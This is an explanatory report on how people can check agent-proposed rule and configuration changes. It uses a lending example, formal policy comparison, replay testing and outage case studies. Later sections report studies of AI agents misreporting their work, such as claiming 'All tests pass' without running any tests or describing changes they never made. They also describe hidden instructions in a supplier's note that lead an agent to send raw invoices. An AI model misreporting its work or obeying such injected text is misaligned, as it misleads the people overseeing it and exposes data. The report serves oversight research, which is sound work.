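30A + 30M + 30V + 10E < 40

A stands for an old account, M for no missed payment, V for verified income and E for an existing customer. Each is 1 if the fact is true and 0 if it isn't. The solver can discard many combinations at once. For example, any applicant with both an old account and no missed payment scores at least 60 under the new rule, so the solver can discard all four combinations where A and M are both 1. The only solution is A = 1 with M, V and E all 0.

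A solution like this is a counterexample, a specific case the approver can look at. If the solver proves that no solution exists, no applicant, past or future, can lose out in that way. Checking any number of old applications can't give the same assurance.

### From firewalls to permissions

Network administrators have had tools like this for a long time. A firewall controls which packets, the small units in which data travels, may enter a network. It checks each packet against a list of rules, starting from the top, and applies the first one that matches. Swapping two rules can therefore let in traffic that the firewall used to block, even though every rule is still there.

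Hazelhurst's *Algorithms for Analysing Firewall and Router Access Lists* (2000) describes how to turn a whole access list into one logical formula. An empty list accepts nothing. Putting an accepting rule at the front of a list adds every packet the rule matches to those the list accepts, and putting a rejecting rule there removes every packet it matches. Once the old and new lists are both formulas, a computer can work out exactly which packets are newly allowed and which are newly denied.

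Hazelhurst's program converted just over 430 rules from an internet provider in about 20 seconds, but displaying the results was harder. A table that began with ports and protocols was fairly small, while one that began with addresses was huge. A complete comparison may therefore be too large for an approver to read.

Cedar is an open-source language from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, for writing rules about who may do what in an application. In June 2025, AWS released a tool that compares two sets of Cedar policies and reports whether the new set is equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable (each set allows something the other doesn't).

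AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives an example from a photo-sharing application. The original policy lets people view and comment on their own photos and on other people's public ones. A developer splits it into three shorter rules that are easier to read, one of which blocks access to private photos. Cedar Analysis reports that the new version is less permissive, because owners can no longer open their own private photos. When the developer turns the block into an exception to the rule on public photos, the tool reports that the revised version is equivalent to the original.

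*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes AWS's computer-checked proofs that the comparison of Cedar policies is sound and complete, provided the underlying solver works correctly. Soundness means that if the analysis finds no difference between policies, they are equivalent. Completeness means that for every difference it reports, there is a real request that the policies treat differently. Cedar's command-line tool shows such a request by default when a check fails. In tests on eight example applications, a typical query took less than 20 milliseconds to prepare and less than 40 to solve.

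IAM Access Analyzer, another AWS tool, can check whether a new policy for a customer's cloud resources grants any access that an existing one doesn't. In an example from AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, the existing policy lets people start and stop only the servers tagged with their own name. The new version drops the tag condition, so the check fails. AWS also shows how to post a failed check as a comment on the pull request, where the approver will see it.

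A pass gives strong assurance that the new policy grants no extra access. A failure is less conclusive because, according to AWS's *Checks for validating policies*, the tool occasionally can't determine whether the policy grants extra access and fails it as a precaution. The tool also analyses only the policies it is given, so it can't determine whether a particular account belongs to the customer's organisation.

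AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) suggests that policies that pass the checks could go ahead automatically while developers review the rest. This could save approvers a lot of time, but it suits organisations that worry only about new access, because a change that locked people out of their own files would still pass.

Neither tool reads points tables, but a lender could make the same kind of comparison between its two rules. If "allowed" means approved, the rules are incomparable, because each approves one group that the other doesn't. But this comparison would miss the 1,000 lost reviews, because neither rule approves those applicants. The lender would have to check separately which applicants are refused without a review.

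How much a tool can prove also depends on the language the rules are written in. According to *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026), exact comparison is infeasible for rules that scan computer logs, because they contain flexible text patterns and nobody knows every event they might have to process. The study therefore compares the structure of the rules. Organisations usually write checks on cloud settings as ordinary programs in languages such as Python. *ControlsDSL* (2026) offers a more restricted language for these checks, in which a solver can verify that two versions are equivalent. A lender that keeps its rule in a points table can get a full comparison, but might lose that ability if it lets the agent rewrite the rule as a program.

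### Running the real system twice

A proof about a policy doesn't cover the files and software around it. In one case, an administrator added database files to a website and a rule to block public access to them. The rule blocked file names ending in ".sql" but not ".sql.gz", so it missed a compressed copy containing users' and administrators' account information. An approver reading the diff would have seen a new protection, even though the change let anyone download the compressed copy.

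Xiang, Mugnier and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications*, used a system called ACtests to find this fault. ACtests runs the real application with its real data, once under the old configuration and once under the new, and sends both the same requests, each made up of a user, an action and an object such as a file. It then reports every request that one configuration allows and the other denies. These requests are the swap set for access.

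The researchers tested 193 Docker images, which are publicly downloadable packages of software and settings. They used each application's official image as the old configuration and other people's published versions as the new ones. ACtests found 874 risky changes, and the researchers classed 168 of them, in 72 images, as dangerous vulnerabilities. They could contact the maintainers about 135 of these. The maintainers confirmed 54 and fixed 44 of those 54.

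They rejected eight others. Some expected their users to lock the data down themselves, and some said the data was already public. A behavioural comparison can show that strangers can now open a file, but the people responsible may still disagree about whether strangers should be able to. Xiang and colleagues measured what ACtests finds but did not test whether it helps administrators make better decisions.

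They then randomly changed access settings in copies of five working systems and compared two ways of finding the affected requests. ACtests replayed requests from each system's past logs, while the other method generated every combination of user, action and object.

| System | Affected requests | Found by replay | Found by generating combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of Wikipedia | 930 | 739 | 930 |
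| University course website | 303 | 242 | 303 |
| Research centre website | 710 | 106 | 710 |
| Research group website | 178 | 19 | 178 |
| Company web proxy | 4,861 | 0 | 4,861 |

Replay worked well where the logs were extensive. Wikipedia's logs covered 18 years, but the company's covered 1.4 days, and replaying them revealed none of the changes. Generating the combinations found all the changes, in under ten minutes for four of the systems and 1.2 hours for Wikipedia. However, someone has to list the users, actions and objects, and the method can't find a change that involves anything missing from those lists.

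The random changes probably make replay seem less effective than it would be for ordinary users, because they affect forgotten pages as often as popular ones. This is a fair test for security, since an attacker may well look for a forgotten page. A lender has reason to use both methods, because generating all sixteen combinations would reveal a group that could lose out even if nobody in it applied last month, and replay would show how many people were in each group.

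A swap set can also be too long to read. ACtests shortens it by grouping similar requests. If a change opens a whole directory, the administrator sees the directory's name instead of a thousand files. ACtests also marks the changes most likely to be dangerous, such as those that expose database files.

Without a comparison like this, a bad change may last a long time. *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (Shen, 2023) points out that when a configuration grants too much access, the system works normally and nobody complains. The lender has a similar problem because applicants who are refused automatically don't know that someone would have read their file last month.

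### Why workflows are harder to compare

The lender's rule gives each applicant one of three outcomes, but a workflow can send an email, update a record, wait for a reply and then do something that depends on the reply. To compare two versions of a workflow, the approver needs to know which actions each one takes and in what order.

*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) analysed 6,003 public workflows from n8n, a product for building workflows by connecting boxes on a canvas. Only 23.27% were a simple chain. Others split and rejoined, looped back on themselves or consisted of several separate parts. All 6,003 used language models, and many public templates are tutorials or demonstrations, so a company's private workflows may look different.

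An approver can look at the picture of an n8n workflow or at its exported file. In one workflow that sorts incoming emails, the instruction to check for mail every 15 minutes appears in the file but not in the picture. The file also includes many elements that do nothing, such as notes. These made up about a quarter of the boxes in Tang and colleagues' collection, and a diff would list changes to them too.

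An approver can't safely ignore every change that looks cosmetic. According to n8n's *Understand execution order*, workflows created since version 1.0 run their branches from the top of the canvas to the bottom, and from left to right if two are level. Suppose a lender's workflow has one branch that checks for an open complaint and another, below it, that sends the refusal letter. If the agent tidies the canvas and moves the letter branch to the top, the letter goes out before the check. In a diff of the exported file, this would look like a change to some coordinates.

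TIBCO's *Order in which Branches are Run* describes a fixed order that doesn't depend on how the branches appear on the screen. An approver who has learned to ignore layout in TIBCO would make a mistake by doing the same in n8n, where layout affects the order.

What a workflow does can also depend on data outside it. Tang and colleagues describe a workflow that reads invoices and compares each with the records in a database. It may then update a record, archive the invoice or pass the decision to a person. If the database changes, the same invoice can lead to a different action even though the workflow is the same. The researchers acknowledge that the workflow file doesn't show what happens when the workflow runs, what a language model will write, how outside services will respond or what the user wanted.

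To compare two versions fairly, the lender would have to run both on the same applications with the same database contents. If a step uses a language model, its answers may vary from run to run, so the lender should run each version several times before attributing a difference to the change. The test also must not send real letters. ACtests handles a similar problem by letting the test read live data while redirecting its writes to a temporary copy and blocking its access to outside services. The lender could replace the mailing step with a stand-in that records each letter instead of sending it. The manager could then see what each version would have done with each past application.

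### What replay can't show

Replay is also the practical choice for many scoring models learned from data. Such a model may combine hundreds of facts in ways nobody wrote down, with too many combinations to list and often too much arithmetic for a solver. The lender can still run last year's applications through the old and new models and look at those with different outcomes.

*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) replays a single case, an account suspected of abusing a referral scheme. The stored facts give four points to "no violation" and three to "misleading ad copy", a category that calls for closing the account. The earlier rule picks the category with the most points, so nothing happens to the account. An amended rule gives priority to the category that calls for closure, so the account is closed. Both outcomes follow correctly from their rules. They differ because the policy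 changed, and a person still has to decide whether that change was right.

Replay works only if the old records contain the facts the new rule uses. If the lender's agent added points for low rent, but past applicants never had to state their rent, the lender couldn't calculate their new scores.

Future applicants may also differ from past ones, partly because of the change itself. Once brokers learn that verified income earns 30 points instead of 20, more of their clients may send in payslips. Both groups in the lender's swap set (300 and 900 applicants) could then grow, and the queue would no longer shrink by 25%.

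The hardest thing to learn from replay is whether the new decisions are better, because the lender has repayment records only for people it lent to. Suppose staff read the files of the 900 applicants who would move from review to approval and lent to 600, of whom 30 (5%) failed to repay. The lender has no repayment records for the other 300, so the failure rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 3.3% (30 in 900), if all 300 would have repaid, to 36.7% (330 in 900), if none would have. The true rate is probably above 5%, since staff presumably turned down the applicants who looked riskiest, but the lender can't tell from its records how far above.

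The lender knows more about the people it would stop lending to. Suppose staff had lent to 350 of the 1,000 applicants with only an old account, and 330 had repaid. The new rule would refuse all 350, so the manager could count 330 good loans that the lender would have lost, which would be a strong argument against the change. The manager still wouldn't know whether the change also breaks the instruction not to approve riskier applicants, because the lender has never lent to the 300 people whose repayments would show this.

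## Side effects outside the displayed change

The lender's comparison of loan outcomes lists four groups of applicants. It omits applicants with only a clean payment record and verified income, because they go to manual review under both rules. But their score rises from 50 to 60, and other parts of the lender's system may also use the score.

Suppose the fraud team has a workflow that checks applicants' identity documents but skips anyone with 60 points or more. Of the 10,000 applicants in the invented month, 1,100 have this combination of facts and now skip the check, or 55 every working day. Staff who read their files may well assume the workflow has already checked their documents.

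The fraud team may have had a good reason for choosing 60. Under the current points, applicants can reach 60 and skip the check only if they have an old account or are existing customers. Under the proposed points, applicants with a new account who aren't customers can skip it too.

The skipped checks are a side effect, an unrequested consequence of the change in a part of the system that the change doesn't mention. The fifth premise holds only if there are no such effects or the approver sees them. Nobody requested the extra refusals either, but the manager can see those in the comparison of the old and new rules. To find the skipped checks, the manager first has to know that the fraud team's workflow exists.

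### Five kinds of side effect

Side effects differ in why an approver misses them, which also affects what would reveal them.

| Kind | Example | Why the approver misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Another system reads the changed value | The fraud team's workflow skips a check at 60 points | The diff shows the value but not what reads it |
| Dormant code wakes | A new setting triggers a calculation that has never run before | Nobody has seen the code fail |
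| Rules interact through their order | Two rules write to the same field, and the later one wins | Each rule looks right on its own |
| The change crosses a limit | A list grows past the maximum that another program accepts | The limit is in the other program, and nothing goes wrong until the list reaches it |
| A group the rule never names loses out | Income is harder to verify for people with several part-time jobs | Neither the rule nor the diff shows who belongs to the group |

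One incident can involve several of these, and the order in which rules run can determine how large a side effect is. Suppose the lender also has a rule that requires an identity check for loans above 10,000 euros. Both rules write to the same field, which holds either "check" or "skip". If the loan-size rule runs last, applicants for large loans still get the check. If the score rule runs last, it replaces "check" with "skip", and none of the 1,100 applicants gets the check. The order made no difference to these applicants before the change, because at 50 points the score rule did not write to the field.

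### Chains of business rules

In business software, one rule's output is often another rule's input. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment built on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage IT requests and equipment. The environment has more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows.

In one example, an agent assigns equipment to a user, who now has more than three items, so a workflow lowers the user's security clearance by one level. That triggers a second workflow, which removes any equipment that requires a higher clearance than the user now has. The agent sees only that its assignment succeeded. In another example, the log of a single operation lists 88 field changes across four tables.

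The researchers gave four AI models 50 tasks with constraints that such chains could break. When the agents saw only their tools' responses, they completed 22% to 38% of the tasks, but only 2% to 8% without breaking a constraint. When they also saw a log of every changed field, they completed 14% to 30% without breaking one. The models date from late 2025, so newer ones may do better. Still, an approver who sees only a preview and a success message has no more information about side effects than the agents had without the log.

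Reading a system's business rules greatly improves models' predictions of side effects. In *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, Sethumadhavan Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict which fields an action on a ServiceNow system would change. They scored each prediction by dividing the number of correctly predicted changes by the number of all changes that were predicted or occurred. For effects in other tables, six of seven models scored 0 without the business rules, and the seventh scored 0.04. With the rules, the models scored between 0.64 and 0.70.

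When two rules wrote different values to the same field, the models scored only 0.55 to 0.60, even when they were given the rules. This test was stricter because the models also had to predict the right value, but the researchers attribute some of the difficulty to the platform, whose configuration doesn't fully show the order in which rules run. The results come from only 37 examples. The lender's manager would face the same task and would read the rules more slowly than a model.

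### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces the outage to a change in database permissions. Certain accounts could already use a set of underlying tables. At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare began making that access explicit so that it could control queries more precisely. This also let the accounts see descriptions of the tables, including their column names. A reviewer of the permission change could have seen all of these effects, and the team intended them.

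One program used column names to build a file for a machine-learning model that scores every request, and customers use the scores to decide which bots may visit their sites. The program queried the columns of a table by name without specifying the database. Once the underlying tables became visible, the query returned their columns too, so the file listed the same features (the traits the model uses) more than once. The query hadn't changed, so it wouldn't have appeared in a diff. To foresee the duplicates, the reviewer would have had to look for queries that listed columns and notice that this one didn't specify a database.

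The proxy, the software that handles visitors' requests, accepted at most 200 features, and the model normally used about 60. Even a reviewer who expected every feature to appear twice would have predicted about 120, within the limit, and might have approved the change. The actual file had more than 200, and Cloudflare's systems sent it to the whole network.

The newer version of the proxy failed when it read the file, and visitors got an error page. The older version kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers whose rules used the score to block bots therefore blocked large numbers of legitimate visitors, while customers whose rules didn't use it noticed nothing. To predict this, a reviewer would have needed to know how both versions handled an oversized file and what each customer did with the scores.

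The zero scores are the closest parallel to the lender's identity check. In both cases the software keeps working, but someone else's rule acts on a number that no longer means what that person assumed.

Even engineers who could see the failures found the cause hard to trace. The permission change was reaching the database gradually, so the program, which ran every five minutes, sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down too, and the team at first suspected an attack. It began investigating at 11:32 and was confident by 13:37 that the file was responsible. It would be unreasonable to expect an approver with half an hour and no failure to investigate to predict the problem.

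### Dormant code at Google Cloud

Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 also began with a configuration change, but in this case the fault was visible in the change itself. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google customer Ventrata, includes Google's full incident report.

On 29 May, Google added a feature to Service Control, a program that checks requests to its cloud services against quotas and other policies. Google released the feature region by region and saw no problems, because the faulty code could run only after a certain kind of policy change. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* describes this code as dormant.

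Two weeks later, a policy change with unintentionally blank fields went into the database, which copied it worldwide within seconds. The dormant code tried to use a missing value, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region. Google identified the cause within ten minutes, but one large region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover.

A reviewer of Google's policy change could have spotted the blank fields if the display included them, but nothing in the policy indicated that a blank field would crash a program. A reviewer of the code on 29 May could have noticed that it lacked proper error handling, but had no blank policy to make the danger obvious. Better checking of the change itself might have prevented Google's outage but not Cloudflare's, because Cloudflare's permission change was correct as written.

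Dormant code also caused Cloudflare's outage of 5 December. Cloudflare turned off an internal testing tool that had no effect on customers' traffic (Cloudflare, 2025). The team followed its standard procedure for disabling rules, but nobody had ever used the disabling switch on this type of rule. The software skipped the rule correctly, then failed when it looked for the rule's results, because of a mistake that had been in the code for many years. An approver might easily have accepted this change, since turning off an unneeded tool sounds safer than adding something new.

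Neither Cloudflare nor Google attributed its outage to an AI agent, but a reviewer would have had the same difficulty no matter who proposed the changes.

### What maps, limits and tests can reveal

A dependency map records which parts of a system read each value and what they produce from it. The lender can use one to trace a change outwards:

1. List the values that the change alters.
2. Add every value that a rule or program produces from something on the list.
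3. Repeat the second step until nothing new appears.

The lender's list starts with the points for account age and verified income, then the score, then the loan outcome and the decision to skip the identity check, and finally anything that depends on those. The manager now knows to look at the fraud team's workflow. The map doesn't show whether anyone will skip the check, so the lender still has to run the workflow on the old and new scores, which would show that only one of the sixteen combinations crosses 60 points.

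An agent with permission to read the rules could prepare the map itself. In tests by Sethumadhavan Nair and colleagues, the stronger models predicted effects in other tables about as well when they had to look up the rules as when the researchers supplied them. Even the best scores were around two-thirds, so the agents would still have missed many effects.

Deciding how much a map should include is also hard. A map that recorded only which tables each query reads might not have shown Cloudflare's reviewer the connection between the permission change and the bot file. A map that treated an account's permissions as an input to all its queries would have included the right query, but perhaps along with hundreds of harmless ones.

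Input limits reject unsuitable values before a program uses them. A check for blank fields would have stopped Google's policy, and a check on the number of features would have stopped Cloudflare's file before it reached the network. Cloudflare's proxy had a limit, but the newer version crashed when the file exceeded that limit instead of continuing with the previous file. Prince says Cloudflare plans stricter checks on the files it generates itself.

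Someone also has to decide what happens when a check fails. After the December outage, Cloudflare said its software would return to a known good state or let traffic through without a score. Letting traffic through may be sensible for a website, but a lender would probably want to hold an application if the identity check failed. An input limit wouldn't reveal the lender's side effect anyway, because 60 is an ordinary score.

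A whole-system test compares the old and new rules across all connected workflows and every field they write. It would find the skipped identity checks even if nobody remembered the fraud team's workflow. At Cloudflare, a test could have revealed the duplicate features if the test database had the same tables and permissions as the real one. The approver would still need software to group the results, because one operation can produce 88 changes.

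The comparison also has to include things that stop happening. In *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems*, Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) had agents experiment on a ServiceNow system to work out its hidden business rules. The agents recovered 14 to 17 of the 20 rules that their notes could express. The rules they missed were ones they had never tried to trigger.

The researchers later switched off a rule that calculated an item's total from its quantity and unit cost. Agents using three different models changed the quantity or cost 14 times in all, and the total stayed empty every time. The agents also read the list of active rules, which no longer included the rule, but none of them removed it from their notes. The researchers point out that the agents' procedure had no step for checking whether an expected effect had failed to appear.

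A skipped identity check may also leave no entry in the log of what the new configuration did. The manager needs to compare that log with the old configuration's to see that 1,100 checks no longer take place.

### Why passing every test doesn't prove there are no side effects

The lender can prove things about its loan rule because the rule has only sixteen possible inputs, but it can't do the same for an open system, where people can add rules and outside programs can use the results.

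Two lenders could have identical systems, except that one has a debt-collection workflow that reads the scores of customers who move abroad. If no test case involves a customer moving abroad, every test gives the same result at both lenders, and a manager who sees only those results can't tell which lender has the extra workflow. Adding such a test case would reveal this workflow. But a lender can run only a finite number of tests, and in an open system there can always be another workflow that reacts only in a situation they don't cover.

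Some of the affected programs may belong to other people. In a separate incident, Cloudflare accidentally changed the order of certain records in the answers from its DNS service, which computers use to find the address behind a website's name. Lookups stopped working for some programs that used the service. A map of Cloudflare's own systems wouldn't have shown which programs depended on the order.

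The lender could allow only listed workflows to read the score, and require anyone who wanted to add one to ask first. The manager could then compare how each one behaves before and after the change. This could rule out particular side effects in the listed workflows, but it wouldn't cover other uses of the score, such as a colleague regularly copying it into a spreadsheet.

### Groups that the rule never mentions

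None of the four facts in the lender's rule concerns an applicant's sex, but changing the points could still affect women and men differently if the facts are more common in one group than in the other.

Suppose women make up 4,000 of the 10,000 applicants and are more likely to have several part-time jobs, which makes their income harder to verify. An invented breakdown of the 1,000 lost reviews and the 300 new ones might look like this:

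| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Review → declined | 600 | 400 |
| Declined → review | 60 | 240 |
| Additional automatic refusals | 540 | 160 |
| Increase in automatic refusal rate | 13.5 percentage points | 2.7 percentage points |

The manager's earlier comparison showed the figures of 1,000 and 300 but not who those people were. Removing verified income from the rule might not solve the problem, since account age or payment history could also be related to sex.

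Massachusetts took action over a similar issue at Earnest, a private student lender. The Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest's automated underwriting models used variables that led to disparate outcomes. One was the cohort default rate, which Gray, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Disparate Impact Lives Massachusetts Attacks AI in Lending*, describe as an average rate of loan defaults for particular colleges. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to reduce the risk that its models would disadvantage Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants.

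Earnest settled for $2.5 million in July 2025, so no court tested these claims. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, the company would stop using both the default rate and a "Knockout Rule" based on immigration status. An approver could have caught the Knockout Rule by reading it. But the default rate looks like a neutral statistic about colleges, and an approver would need data on who attended them to see its effect.

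US lenders now face less federal pressure to look for such effects. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau decided to stop using disparate-impact analysis under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). This analysis uses statistics to identify lending practices that disadvantage a group, even unintentionally. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau's reading of the law. A lender may also have to answer to a state, as Earnest did.

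To see how the change affects a group, the approver needs to know which past applicants belonged to it and what each would have received under the old and new rules. A lender that doesn't record group membership may have to estimate it, and errors in the estimates could hide a real difference. A separate team could hold the membership data and give the approver only the totals, so that staff who decide on loans don't see it.

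The manager also needs enough applicants in each group. In a group of only 20, three extra refusals raise the refusal rate by 15 percentage points, which may be chance. Repayment records would help show whether the reweighted facts predict repayment well enough to justify the difference. The lender could then look for other weights that predict repayment equally well and refuse fewer women.

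## The agent's own summary and evidence

The lender's manager could learn about the extra refusals, the skipped identity checks and the effect on women only if somebody ran comparisons, and the agent supplied none. It gave the manager the diff and a summary, in which it reported that it had rebalanced two weights, that the thresholds were unchanged, and that the manual-review queue would fall by 25%. The sixth premise requires an account like this to be true and complete.

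### Three ways a summary can mislead

Some summaries are false. If the agent had lowered the approval threshold to 65 and still written "Thresholds unchanged", the manager could have caught the false statement by looking at the diff.

Other summaries are true but leave out something the approver needs. A summary can even include everything and still mislead by what it emphasises, as in this invented version for the lender:

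> The manual-review queue falls by 25%. Each month, 900 applicants are approved immediately instead of waiting, and 300 who used to be declined get a review. Another 400 move from approved to review, and 1,000 move from review to declined.

All four groups are there, but a manager in a hurry may stop at the good news and never reach the largest group.

All three statements in the summary the lender's agent wrote are correct, but they leave out the 1,000 applicants who are now refused instead of getting a review. The word "rebalanced" also makes the change sound neutral.

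No summary can mention everything, so whether one is complete depends on what the approver has to decide. The manager asked for a shorter queue without riskier approvals, so they need to know what will happen to the people in the queue and who will start getting loans without a review.

A statement may also be true without the agent having any evidence for it. The manager can't tell from "falls by 25%" whether the agent ran the new rule on past applications or guessed well. Even a real test may not support the agent's claim. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a paper on checking research by AI systems, points out that a passing check certifies only what was put through it, not the author's claim. For example, a test might confirm that the lender's software can load the new points table without measuring the rule's effect on the length of the queue.

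An agent could also hide a fault deliberately, and an approver who had only the agent's account couldn't tell this from an honest omission.

### Pull requests that don't match their descriptions

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for mismatches in 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. They gave each description a score between 0 and 1:

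score = 0.3 × length + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task

The first part reflects whether the description is long enough for the amount of code changed. The second reflects whether the kinds of files the description mentions, such as tests, were changed. The third reflects whether its wording fits the type of task, such as a bug fix. The researchers counted any score below 0.61 as a clear mismatch.

Suppose a description claims new tests but no test file changed. If it scores 0 for file types and 1 for the other parts, its total is 0.6 and the method flags it. A one-line description of an enormous change might score 0 for length and 1 for the rest, which would total 0.7 and pass.

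The method flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. Two of the researchers checked it by labelling 600 pull requests by hand. In this sample, about 74% of the flags were correct, but the method flagged only 55% of the real mismatches. The true rate may therefore be well above 1.7%, but the 600 weren't a simple random sample, so scaling up the 1.7% wouldn't give a reliable estimate.

The rate was 0.4% for Devin, 0.8% for OpenAI Codex, 4.5% for Cursor and 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The pull requests date from July 2025 or earlier, so this ranking may not hold for current versions.

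Gong and colleagues also classified 432 partial or clear mismatches by hand. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that the agent hadn't made. Another 22.0% understated the scope of the change, and 18.8% contained placeholder or generic text. Some of these are easy to spot. The researchers advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Developers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with clear mismatches, compared with 80.0% of the others. The rate may be lower because reviewers noticed the mismatches or because the agents hadn't finished the work.

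*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) is more reassuring. It used language models to measure how closely descriptions matched the edits in meaning. Agents' descriptions scored slightly higher than people's, with medians of 0.94 versus 0.93 on one model and 0.83 versus 0.81 on another. But the study covered only merged pull requests, which leaves out most of the mismatches. In Gong and colleagues' data, developers merged only 115 of the 406 pull requests with clear mismatches, and those 115 made up about 0.6% of all merged pull requests.

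Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that agents described individual commits (the saved steps that make up a pull request) better than people did, but people were slightly better at summarising the whole pull request. An approver usually needs a summary of the whole, since correct descriptions of each edit may not show what the edits do together.

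Similarity in meaning is also a weak test of whether a summary is true. "Thresholds unchanged" and "thresholds changed" are about the same subject, so a similarity measure may rate them as nearly alike. When Gong and colleagues tried a similarity model as a detector, it flagged 60% of all pull requests, and only about 8% of its flags in the hand-labelled sample were correct.

All of these methods would probably miss the problem with the lender's summary, because they compare a description with the text of a change, and this summary omits something about the rule's behaviour. The summary is a reasonable length for a diff with two changed numbers, and it describes the right settings.

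### How much of the work a final report covers

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions, using 5,851 recorded sessions with real developers. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions.

Most of what a report leaves out, such as every file the agent opened, probably doesn't matter. When an agent followed its plan, its report tended to match what it had done. The more worrying result is that the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead. At the lender, an agent might plan to run the new weights on last year's applications, skip that step, and still write a report that reads as though it had done so.

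The researchers compared broad types of action, such as reading a file or running a command, so this pattern doesn't prove that any particular report was false. But some individual reports were unsupported. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. Another claimed to have created a pull request, but its log contained no such action.

The researchers also checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for only 36. These came from the claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, so the share of all claims with support could be much higher. An AI model that judged the same claims accepted 66.

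An approver can't treat missing actions in an agent's report as a warning sign. When developers later changed or removed the agent's code, the reports had left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than when developers left the code unchanged.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) studies papers in which AI research agents attribute numbers to the wrong experiment. It estimates that inserting values directly from the recorded results, instead of having agents type them, would prevent most of these errors and make the work far easier to verify. It also tested a cautious automatic checker, which certified 23% of the claims with over 90% precision. Most of the remaining claims turned out to be traceable, so people should check them rather than assume they are false.

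At the lender, the 25% figure could link to the run that produced it, showing both versions of the rule, the dates of the applications and the applicants in each group. Developers can also train agents to report more honestly, but the link would let the manager check the figure without relying on the agent's honesty.

### Four ways to display the same request

Better evidence can change what people approve. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. In one scenario, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the volunteer can't tell from the request alone that the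 file contains raw invoices.

Each volunteer used one of four displays for 12 requests, six legitimate and six that broke the user's instructions. The simplest display gave a short description of the action. The next added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also included the user's original instructions and a chronological log of every earlier step. The last contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the action's consequence. It stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and linked to the steps that supported this statement.

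| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| With instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the benefit of organising it is less certain. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, the researchers estimated that organising the information cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a cut of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People decided about five seconds faster with the organised display than with the full log.

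The organised display did not help people catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps. They approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with either display. This matters for connected business rules, where a single sentence about the consequence may not explain how one change leads to another.

Approvers also accepted fewer legitimate requests with each step, which would matter more in practice than in the experiment. Suppose 10 of a lender's 1,000 changes are harmful and the approval rates are the same as in the experiment. Moving from the short description to the organised display would stop about three more harmful changes and wrongly refuse about 58 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if a harmful change means thousands of bad loan decisions, but the lender would have to allow time for the extra refusals.

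The participants were volunteers recruited through social media, and the researchers hadn't preregistered their analysis. The displays also contained correct information, which a real system can't guarantee. In a separate test, the software that tracks the agent's steps detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so an approver would have seen no warning about the other 13. Its output is still better evidence than the agent's summary, because the software never relied on the agent's description of its own work.

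A similar display for the lender could begin with the manager's instruction not to approve riskier applicants. Below the two new weights, it could show that, of the applicants who now get a review, 900 would get loans without one and 1,000 would be refused without one. Each number would link to a list of those applicants.

### Why checking has to be cheap

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a display meant to make an agent's work easier to check, which had mixed results. The display listed the task's requirements, such as finding the price for a particular date, and the agent's assumptions. It marked each requirement with a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and people could click through to the supporting screenshot.

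Twelve employees of a large technology company used this display for some answers and an ordinary record of the agent's steps for others. When they identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary record. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% with the new display and 73% with the record. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 for the record. The study was too small to measure these differences precisely.

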